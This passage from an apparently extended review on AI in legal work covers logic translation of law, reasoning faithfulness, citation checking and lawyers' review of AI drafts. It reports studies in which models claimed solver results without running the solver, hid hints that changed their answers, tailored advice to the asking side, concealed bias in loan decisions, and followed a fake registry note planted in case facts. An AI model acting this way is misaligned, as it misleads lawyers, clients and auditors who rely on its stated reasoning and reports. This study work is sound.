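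Translating statutes by hand is slow and expensive. Direct File, the US tax authority's filing software, took more than two years and $16 million to build. Since 2025, researchers have therefore put much of their effort into having language models do the translation.

### Error rates of automatic translation

Several studies measure how often the translations are wrong. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on the 100 SARA cases whose answer is an amount of tax. Models either calculated the amount directly or translated the statutes and facts into Prolog. If the Prolog program didn't run properly within ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

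| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| OpenAI o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| OpenAI o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| OpenAI o3, two Prolog programs that agree | 65 | 9 | 26 |

With GPT-5, the main effect of translation was to replace answers, both right and wrong, with refusals. Of the 66 programs that produced an amount, 13 (about 20%) were wrong. For o3, the figure was 17%. Accepting only answers on which two programs agreed reduced it to 12%, which suggests that the model often made the same mistake twice.

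The fact that a program runs is weak evidence that it is correct. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law were valid Catala code. "Valid" means only that the code follows the language's grammar, so a rule with "and" in place of "or" would still pass.

In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had GPT-5.1 recreate 95 decision models from legal text. A Dutch government website uses the official versions to tell people whether they need a permit for activities such as putting up a wind turbine. On average, GPT-5.1's versions gave the same result as the official ones in 51% to 53% of test scenarios. GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning switched off, so these figures probably understate what it could do.

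Contracts add the problem of unstated assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) used strict logic to relabel 400 examples from a dataset of confidentiality agreements. Each label records whether a clause implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They changed 109 labels, most often from "implied" to "open". One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Most readers would conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement, but this strictly follows only if the agreement states the purpose.

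A model that translates legal text into logic has to decide which assumptions to write down. When five models translated clauses for the Z3 solver, Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations led to wrong answers 25.5% of the time, and those of three other models did so more than half the time. Some translations added invented rules, such as a duty that continues after the contract ends. People also find the task hard. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, so some of the apparent errors are debatable. Lawyers can disagree in the same way about whether a case supports a claim.

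Wang and colleagues also had the models report what the solver would find. In 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, the model gave a result without running the solver, and that result differed from the solver's actual result. A product that advertises solver-checked reasoning therefore has to show the solver's output rather than a model's account of it.

### Tax forms in Lean

The best results come from Han, Takashima and colleagues in *Law And Order* (October 2026). They translated US tax forms and their instructions into over 10,000 lines of Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Each calculated box on a form became a separate function. The system ran the program on sample tax returns, compared every box with the correct value and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong value. Han and colleagues then tested the finished program on accountant-written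 returns that the system had never been given.

For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38% of returns fully right by direct calculation and 66% with web search. Its translated program got 95% right before repairs and 100% after. With the same method, five other recent models got 72.5% to 95% right, and a small Qwen model got none right. One faulty function can make many returns wrong. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 got 91% of boxes right but only 35% of returns, mainly because of an error in the line that computes the refund.

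Even a perfect test score doesn't prove that a program matches the forms. The test returns for 2024 used nearly every box but only 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it takes for different taxpayers. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and looked for formal proofs that each function always gave the same results as a reference program. They found proofs for 43. Six of the other seven functions (12% of the sample) contained errors by Opus 5.5, although its programs had computed about 98% of boxes correctly in the tests.

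The seventh mismatch was an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions. A proof can show that two programs agree, but someone still has to read the instructions to find out whether either is right.

### Errors that look correct

Some translations run, contain no contradictions and still misstate the law. In one GDPR case that Nguyen and colleagues examined, a medical provider assesses a manufacturer's workers, and the manufacturer wants the detailed results, including anxiety scores and medication. The GDPR allows health professionals to process such data for occupational medicine. The encoding treated the whole assessment program as one activity, so it extended this exception to the manufacturer's personnel department. Four AI reviewers gave the example passing scores, and only human review caught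 the error.

A solver can help find such errors by comparing several translations of the same law. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models translate ten provisions of EU law into logic. For each pair of translations, a solver listed the combinations of facts on which the two gave different answers. A language model then turned selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to judge. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare differed on at least one combination.

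In one story, a company sells the police a system that sorts people by race from their facial features. The system is illegal under four models' translations of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act into logic, and legal under four other models' translations. The translations differ on whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or covers only lawfully acquired data, and legal commentators dispute the same clause. A solver using only one of these translations would have returned a definite answer without revealing the dispute.

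Other disagreements were plain mistakes. For a rule on unfair contract terms, Kimi K2.5 required two conditions when either is enough. Comparing two translations of the provision exposed this error but missed another that both contained. The models also saw only the text of each provision, and they might agree more often if they had the definitions and guidelines that a lawyer would consult.

### Open texture

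Better translation can't remove every such choice. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that legal terms have an "open texture", meaning that no wording settles every case in advance. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car is one.

Hart gave two connected reasons. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Those who banned vehicles from the park valued quiet over drivers' convenience, but they never weighed it against children's enjoyment of toy cars. Someone has to make that choice when the case arises. A longer definition doesn't remove the problem, because it uses general words that have unclear cases of their own.

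Before a solver can determine whether a ban on vehicles covers a toy car, the encoder must specify whether the toy car is a vehicle. The solver will prove a result from either choice. If the encoder leaves the question open, the solver can't prove that the ban applies or that it doesn't. With a term like "reasonable", this can happen in nearly every contested case.

The meaning of a legal term in an unforeseen case may stay open until a court decides it. Mathematics has less of this problem because mathematicians can fix what a term means before a proof begins. Lean now checks many AI-written proofs, with what *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) calls "absolute guarantees".

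The main reply to Hart's argument is that much of tax, benefits and deadline law is precise enough to encode. In one of the Dutch rules, the owner of a wind turbine must notify the authorities if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two meters across, is outside the North Sea and isn't part of a wind farm with three or more turbines. Few disputes will arise over whether a turbine meets these conditions. Hart's argument allows for this, since he accepts that most terms have clear cases. The results for GPT-6 show that a program can handle thousands of lines of such rules.

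The reply is convincing for routine calculations, but the evidence covers less law than it seems to. SARA encodes a version of the tax code that was first edited to remove ambiguities. Tax forms are easier to encode than statutes because the tax authority already interpreted the law when it wrote them. L4L and LexGuard handle only statutes and leave open-textured rules to future work.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to combine solvers with human judgment, though they haven't tested it. When the solver can't reach a conclusion, it would look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question. For the confidentiality clause, the only assumption needed is that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept it.

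## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

When a solver proves that Sofia has a right to her data, the proof is also how it reached its answer. A language model may instead settle on an answer for some other reason and write an argument to fit. A lawyer can therefore ask both whether the argument is sound and whether it led the model to its answer. The reasoning is called faithful if it did. Reasoning can be faithful without being sound, for example when the model relied on a mistaken rule, and the reverse is also possible.

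In the earlier example, a man paid support for a child who turned out not to be his. Suppose his lawyer asks an assistant whether the man can recover the money, and mentions representing him. The assistant answers yes, citing the rule on unjust enrichment in Article 985 of the Civil Code. The mother's lawyer then describes the same facts, and the assistant answers no, citing the same article's exception for moral duties. Both citations are real, and a competent lawyer could file either argument. But the answer depended on which side asked, and neither answer mentions that, so someone who reads only one of them can't notice it.

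This example is invented, but *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in simulated legal consultations, reports the same pattern. The models started from the client's account and interests, then used real legal knowledge to support them. The cue can also come from a document. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) found that models answering questions on EU law tended to trust false references that looked authoritative.

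### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint very likely caused the switch.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

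Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. In cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

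Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, the newest from early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

These figures don't show that newer models are more faithful than the ones Anthropic tested. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies may have judged acknowledgment differently. The choice of judge makes a large difference. For the professor hint, a method that first searched for keywords counted 97.3% of cases as acknowledged, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 53.9%.

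By Claude's count, models most often disclosed hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key (79.4%). They least often disclosed a claim that they had given the hinted answer before (35.5%), and second least often the professor's opinion. This is a problem for legal work because a lawyer who mentions a view of the case gives much the same kind of hint as the professor.

In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A lawyer who receives only the finished memo would miss most of the acknowledgments in the reasoning.

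*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the child-support example, knowing who the client is might only prompt the model to look for exceptions, and the exception it finds might then determine the answer. The reasoning would then be incomplete but not false. The objection is fair, but the omission still matters to the lawyer, because the model would have looked elsewhere if the client had been the other party.

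*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined 1,462 sentences that steered a small reasoning model toward a user's wrong suggestion. In 41% of them, the model constructed plausible but incorrect reasoning, which a check for soundness could catch. An argument for a wrong answer must contain an error somewhere, but many legal questions have a reasonable argument on each side. On those questions, a hint can determine the model's answer without introducing an error into its reasoning.

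### Changing the reasoning

Another test is to edit the reasoning. If a researcher deletes steps or inserts a mistake and the answer stays the same, the steps probably didn't produce it. Young describes early experiments of this kind on Claude models, where the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning. They counted the model as faithful if the argument changed its reasoning or answer, and if the reasoning agreed with the answer and explained any change of position. Twelve downloadable models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they contradicted themselves without explanation. The test included 1,082 legal questions, and failures were less common in law than in mathematics or code.

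This is only mildly reassuring. A model can pass by following the flawed argument to its wrong conclusion, which is easier in law, where more positions are arguable. Under the definition as written, a model fails if it spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, because the answer hasn't changed, even though a lawyer would prefer that model.

### Tests on legal decisions

In the most direct legal test, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (*Cited but Not Consulted*, October 2026) gave models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether there had been a violation of Article 8 (private and family life) of the European Convention on Human Rights. They then asked about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) with the same facts. They also ran versions with US court opinions and confidentiality agreements. The instructions required models to name the authority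 they relied on, and across all the tasks models named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers.

Changing the article changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of the human rights cases, depending on the model. But an unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. The confidentiality agreements give a clearer result because the two questions had different right answers for 12 of the 30 contracts. The models changed their answer in 50% to 67% of those 12 and wrongly gave both questions the same answer in the rest.

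Even this doesn't prove the reasoning was unfaithful, because a model could have read the right clause and misunderstood it. Some of the changes are also noise, since merely rewording the question about Article 8 changed 14% to 23% of verdicts.

Sadhu and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that the verdict came first. After each sentence of reasoning, they estimated from the model's internal state which verdict it was leaning toward. They found no human rights case in which the model settled on a verdict before naming the article. But the models usually named the article in their opening sentence, as instructed, so they had little chance of finding one.

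In a different test, models had to choose which holding fitted a passage after the name of the cited US precedent was replaced with "Doe v. Roe". Replacing the name changed their choice in at most 21.7% of cases. This is weak evidence that the models ignored the precedent, since the rest of the passage may have been enough for them, or for a good lawyer, to identify the holding.

The models responded readily to an illegitimate cue. Sadhu and colleagues added a fake registry note to the facts, instructing the model to find a violation. With the note, 73% to 96% of the verdicts found a violation, although many would have done so anyway. The verdict changed from the model's original in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. All these results come from models much smaller than the leading ones, with about 30 cases per task.

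*JPO* (2026), which trains models to predict criminal judgments, varies the facts instead. Legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change too. *JPO* treats a matching change in the prediction as evidence that the written reasoning produced the prediction. The test shows whether the model uses the fact, but a model could use it without relying on the written reasoning.

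*JPO* also identifies one source of backward reasoning. In early experiments, a teacher model that had seen the court's judgment reasoned backward from it when writing explanations to train the new model. Requiring the teacher to reason forward from the facts made the trained model's predictions more accurate and more responsive to the changed facts.

### Citations attached after the answer

Citations raise the same question. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A citation can meet the first two conditions but fail the third if the model generates the statement from its training and then finds a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. When a system writes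 an answer and adds citations in a second pass, those citations are unfaithful by design. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's 2024 tool worked this way.

To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, answer ordinary questions from Wikipedia. They then copied a few words of an answer into a document the model had not cited for them, and asked again. The model now cited that document for the statement 12% of the time if it was a random document, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. These percentages exclude answers that didn't repeat the original statement.

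Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and counted every answer. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article on Ledger was still available.

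Citations moved like this for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model would not have cited those documents for those statements without the added words. The gap between 57% and 15% shows how much the result depends on the model, the planted text and the scoring.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. But the agents received fixed documents instead of searching for their own, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit in normal use.

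The models in these experiments may have behaved reasonably, since a model that has to answer from its documents can reasonably cite a document once the words are in it. The test shows that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but it doesn't prove that the original answer came from memory. Matching words is a poor method in law because much of the text in an opinion is not the court's own view. Neither study used legal documents, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on a legal research tool.

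### Judges' reasons

Judges' written reasons may not reflect the causes of their decisions either. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Half the judges read about a defendant who regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, and the other half about one who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The experiment also varied whether the precedent favored upholding the conviction. The precedent had no detectable effect on the outcome, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, many judges discussed the precedent, and none mentioned the defendant's character.

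Only 31 judges took part in the earlier experiment, and a later one did not find the same effect. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered and at best weak evidence that the law did.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the war crimes experiment 100 times on GPT-4o. The model upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favored reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. GPT-4o mentioned the precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. So far, its reasons matched its behavior better than the judges' did.

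Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and instructed it to take sympathy into account. The defendant's character still had no significant effect, and the effect of the precedent disappeared. GPT-4o still cited precedent in 89% of its explanations, so, like the judges, it was now giving a reason that made no measurable difference to its decisions.

Written reasoning can omit influences other than bias. Chinese judges aren't allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, but Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedents seemed to influence judges significantly, though the judges rarely mentioned them. Omitting an improper influence is harder to defend. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) showed that Chinese judges influenced by improper factors justified the result by stretching legal concepts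 or drawing different conclusions from the facts.

### When it matters

For a court filing, it doesn't matter whether the written reasoning produced the answer, because a brief is judged on its arguments. Lawyers routinely start from the result their client wants and then look for authority. When Castel rejected the three-year limit in *Mata*, how the lawyers had arrived at their argument made no difference. The judge has the whole argument and can read the authorities, and the other side has a strong incentive to attack any weak step.

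It is less convincing for legal advice. A client wants to know what a court is likely to decide, and a sound argument for one side isn't enough to predict that. In the child-support example, the man and the mother could each hear that they would win. A lawyer can guard against this fairly easily by asking the question again from the other side, or without revealing who the client is, and seeing whether the answer changes.

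Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant for thousands of future questions. If the written reasoning produces the answers, a mistaken rule in it shows where the assistant will go wrong next. If it doesn't, correcting the written rule can leave the real cause of the error in place. Training may make the reasoning more faithful. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), several training methods made models much more likely to mention a hint they had used, and one also made them less likely to follow wrong hints. But the experiments used arithmetic problems, which are very different from legal argument.

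Faithful reasoning matters most when a model makes decisions about people, because auditors may rely on its stated reasons to detect bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions by changing one detail of an application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to an auditor who saw only one.

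That judges do the same is a poor defense of automated decisions, because biases vary among judges, while a widely used model can repeat the same bias in every case. Writing reasons can also improve a judge's decision. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) lists constraining judges' discretion among the purposes of giving reasons. In the experiments in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), a prompt that created negative feelings toward a defendant had less effect on Chinese judges who wrote their reasons before deciding. Delegating the writing, as judges do with law clerks, reinforced the bias. If delegating to a model has the same effect, a judge who decides first and then has the model draft the reasons could make a biased decision worse.

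Models have one advantage over judges here, because an auditor can run the same case hundreds of times and change one detail. The loan study found biases this way, most of which an auditor would have missed by reading only the explanations.

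## Second checkers, abstention and human review

A lawyer can stop a doubtful citation in three ways before filing a brief. The model can abstain by replying that none of the available authorities fits, a second model can disagree with the first, or a person can open the source and read it. All three take human time, so how far to go depends on how much harm a wrong citation would do.

### When no authority fits

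Most tests of legal AI include the right authority among the candidates. In real research it is often missing, which is when a tool is most likely to make one up. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit quoted a California court's observation that hallucinations are more likely when little or no authority supports what the lawyer has asked for.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, M. Mikail Demir tested what models do in this situation using CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case and originally gave its holding in a parenthetical after the citation. CaseHOLD removes the parenthetical and offers five holdings: the real one and four with similar wording from other citations. Demir added a sixth option, that none of them is right. In 1,670 randomly chosen items out of the 5,314 in the test, Demir then replaced the real holding with a similar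 one from another case, making the sixth option correct.

One passage concerns a court's refusal to create a new remedy in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. The replacement holding was about raising claims and seeking remedies too late. Because it sounds related, all six generative models (ordinary language models that write text) chose it. Three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

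A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026, and a community index listed more than 170 by October. Decision models suit citation checks because the answer must be either one of the listed holdings or "none of these".

| | Correct, original test | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Cost per 1,000 questions |
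|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | | |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
| **Generative models** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | $0.065 |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | $0.234 |
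| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | $0.066 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

When no holding was right, the generative models still chose one in 38% to 86% of items. Jev did so in 30%, but it also abstained on more than a quarter of the items that had a right answer. Accuracy on the original test poorly predicted whether a model would abstain when it should. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored four points higher than Mistral Small on that test, but chose a wrong holding far more often when no holding was right.

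The main advantage of decision models is price. As a group, they did less well than Jev's score suggests, and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding less often than three of the four decision models. A user can make a decision model more cautious by lowering the probability of "none" at which it abstains. When Demir adjusted pplx-decider to abstain wrongly as often as Gemini, pplx-decider recognized 57.7% of the items without a right answer, compared with 62.2% for Gemini.

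Demir's test was limited because the models saw the citing passage and the options but never the cited opinion. They were predicting what a court had written, whereas a lawyer would open the case. The generative models ran at low reasoning settings, and none was its company's most capable model. Demir also did not test cases where the right authority is missing because a later court overruled it or because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, both of which can happen in practice.

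### Probabilities a lawyer can act on

A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that of all the answers to which a model gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. With calibrated probabilities, a lawyer can work out which citations to check. Let *k* be the cost of a wrong citation, measured in reviews, so that *k* = 10 means a wrong citation does as much harm as ten reviews cost. If a citation has probability *p* of being wrong, the expected cost of leaving it unchecked is *p* × *k*, and checking it costs 1. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

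> p > 1/k

At *k* = 10, the lawyer should read every source with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

Generative models can also give a confidence level, but it tends to be too high. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and a confidence level. When none of the holdings was right but the model chose one anyway, its average confidence was 91%. The usual measure of such errors is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, Demir sorted the answers into ten groups by stated probability and averaged the gaps between each group's average probability and its share of right answers, giving larger groups more weight. The error was 0.29 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.07 and 0.08 for the two decision models in the pilot.

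GPT-6 Luna's confidence was still somewhat informative. Rejecting every answer with confidence below 90% reduced its wrong choices to about the same level as using a decision model as a second check. But a user can only find such a cutoff by testing the model on examples with known answers. Decision models aren't fully reliable either. Demir cites studies in which their calibration changed with the wording of a question, and in which Jev stayed confident even though the question contained no relevant information.

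Many law firms can't send client documents to an outside service, so Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card and used no labeled answers. The small model's calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025, and it then chose wrong holdings about as often as Jev did. A firm could run this model on its own computers, but the model would inherit Jev's mistakes.

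### When two models have to agree

The second way to stop a bad citation is to accept an answer only if two models agree on it and send the rest to a person. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider, which added about 1% to the cost of running Gemini. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where the models sent an item to a person although the right holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

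For 1,000 items, the total cost at three values of *k*, in units of one review, is as follows:

| | Gemini alone | Both models must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 184 | 94 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 30 | 127 |
| Total cost, *k* = 1 | 214 | 221 |
| Total cost, *k* = 5 | 950 | 597 |
| Total cost, *k* = 10 | 1,870 | 1,067 |

The second model prevents 90 wrong citations and causes 97 extra reviews, so it pays for itself once

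> k > (12.7 − 3.0) / (18.4 − 9.4) ≈ 1.1

Suppose a review takes ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $50. Requiring agreement then saves money if a wrong citation costs more than about $54 on average. A 1% chance of a $15,000 fine alone has an expected cost of $150. Demir knows of no measured value for legal research of *k*, the cost of a wrong citation divided by the cost of a review. It surely differs between a first draft and an appeal brief, but it is hard to think of a court filing where it would be below 1.1.

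This calculation slightly favors the second model because it leaves out the time a person spends reviewing items where the right holding really was missing. At the published rates, a person would have to review more than a third of all items when both models must agree, and less than a quarter with Gemini alone. Counting every review raises the break-even value of *k* to at most about 2.1.

The break-even value also depends on how often the right authority is missing, which Demir set at 31%. If the right holding were always there, the value would be at least 1.5, because Gemini would make fewer errors for the second model to catch, while the unnecessary reviews would continue.

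Wrong citations also halve partly because the pair accepts fewer citations. By the same rough calculation, about 24% of the citations accepted are wrong when Gemini checks alone, compared with about 15% when both models must accept. A lawyer who read only the rejected items would still file many bad citations. Stricter settings can reduce the number of wrong citations further. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person and let through about 2% wrong citations or fewer.

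### Errors that checkers share

Two checkers help most when they make different mistakes. Demir and Canbaz found in PARCEL that some models tend to get hard claims wrong that others get right, which is a reason to expect a second model to help. But pplx-decider chose the same wrong holding as Gemini in about half of the cases where Gemini was wrong, or 9.4% of all items. On its own, pplx-decider cites a wrong holding on about 26% of items. If its errors were independent of Gemini's, both would be wrong on only about 5% of items, and they would choose the same wrong holding less often than that.

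In the *Bernal* item, the replacement holding shared the passage's vocabulary, and all six generative models, from five companies, wrongly accepted it. Any two of them would have agreed, so choosing a second checker from another company doesn't guarantee different mistakes. A checker that uses different evidence, such as a database lookup or a text search of the opinion, is probably a better choice. It can also fail, but for reasons largely unrelated to those that lead a language model to accept a false holding.

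A lawyer can also overestimate what a second tool checks. Glenn Ellis, a solo practitioner in Philadelphia, told a federal court that the writing tools Grammarly and ProWritingAid had probably inserted errors into a brief and that Lexis+ AI had not caught them, according to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case*. Some of the errors seemed to be quotation marks around passages Ellis had meant as paraphrases. A search for the quoted words would have found these errors. On 3 October 2025, Judge Amit Mehta called Ellis's use of AI reckless and ordered payment of the other side's fees and costs for the extra work, Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Attorney's 'Reckless' AI Use Demands Sanctions* (2025) reports.

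### What people do with AI drafts

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on people who do legal work with AI, a randomized trial. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students from Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, such as writing a memo or analyzing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that didn't search legal sources, and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that did. The researchers randomly assigned which tool each student used for each task.

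AI raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. It also improved the quality of the work. An earlier trial with GPT-4, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

The students did not remove all of the AI's errors. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* quotes the study's count of 11 hallucinations in the assignments completed with o1-preview. If every student finished, there were about 250 of these assignments, so the errors were uncommon. vLex sells Vincent, but LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) also reports that students who used Vincent had about the same hallucination rate as students without AI.

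The trial can't show how well practicing lawyers check the output of current tools, because the participants were students, whose names don't go on court filings, and the tools date from late 2024. There seems to be no published trial that plants errors in AI drafts and counts how many of them lawyers catch. Such a trial would give a recall figure for lawyers, comparable to those for automated checkers.

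### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The legal scholar Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI is worth much less to lawyers than its sellers suggest. In a passage quoted on the website Xira, Yuvaraj defines the net value of an AI model as the efficiency gain minus the cost of checking its output by hand. The University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) restates Yuvaraj's hypothesis that any efficiency gain brings a "correspondingly greater cost of verification", often leaving almost no net value. According to the summary in LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, automated checking doesn't solve this because a lawyer still can't be sure that the output is true or see how the system reached it.

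One reply is that a careful lawyer reads the cited cases anyway. If reading them takes up a share *r* of the time for a task, and AI makes the rest of the work *s* times faster, the new time as a share of the old is

> r + (1 − r)/s

Suppose a research memo takes six hours, half of it spent reading 20 cases. If the lawyer still reads every case in full and AI halves the other three hours, the memo takes four and a half hours, which saves 25% of the time. Even an instant draft would save no more than 50%. For a client email where reading takes only 10% of the time, the same tool would save 45%. Full checking therefore reduces the time AI can save, especially in legal research, but still leaves some saving.

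Bad citations can cancel the time saved, though, because someone has to read each case, reject it and find a replacement. If that takes half an hour, three bad citations among the 20 use up the hour and a half that AI saved on the memo. One bad citation leaves an hour saved. The time needed for checking therefore depends on the number of citations and the share that are bad. Yuvaraj hypothesizes that it is tied to the size of the efficiency gain, but a faster draft doesn't necessarily contain more citations or worse ones.

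Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument rests on no new evidence, and that a lawyer can use AI for only some parts of a file. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little checking, from core legal work, which takes a lot. One of the researchers from the student trial argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that lawyers who use AI should be compared with similar lawyers who don't.

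The trial is evidence against the strongest form of the paradox, since students were more productive with Vincent without introducing more hallucinations. But it doesn't settle the matter for work that needs full verification. Some errors remained in the o1-preview assignments, so those students evidently hadn't checked everything, and a full check would have taken them longer.

### Filings that nobody checked

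The argument about cost assumes that lawyers do the checking. In *Whiting*, decided three weeks before *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the briefs of two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. Their appeals arose from an incident at a city fireworks show in 2022. The judges counted only clear cases and left out typos and sloppy citations. Their list includes failures of several kinds:

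- The briefs cited "Berg v. Knox Cnty., 2024 WL 2012345", which the judges could not find. The only document on Westlaw that cites a Sixth Circuit decision of that name is the lawyers' own brief.
- They cited "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty." with a reference that leads to decisions of another court. The Sixth Circuit did decide a case of that name in 2023, but it upheld the type of sanction that the brief said a court could not impose on people without a lawyer.
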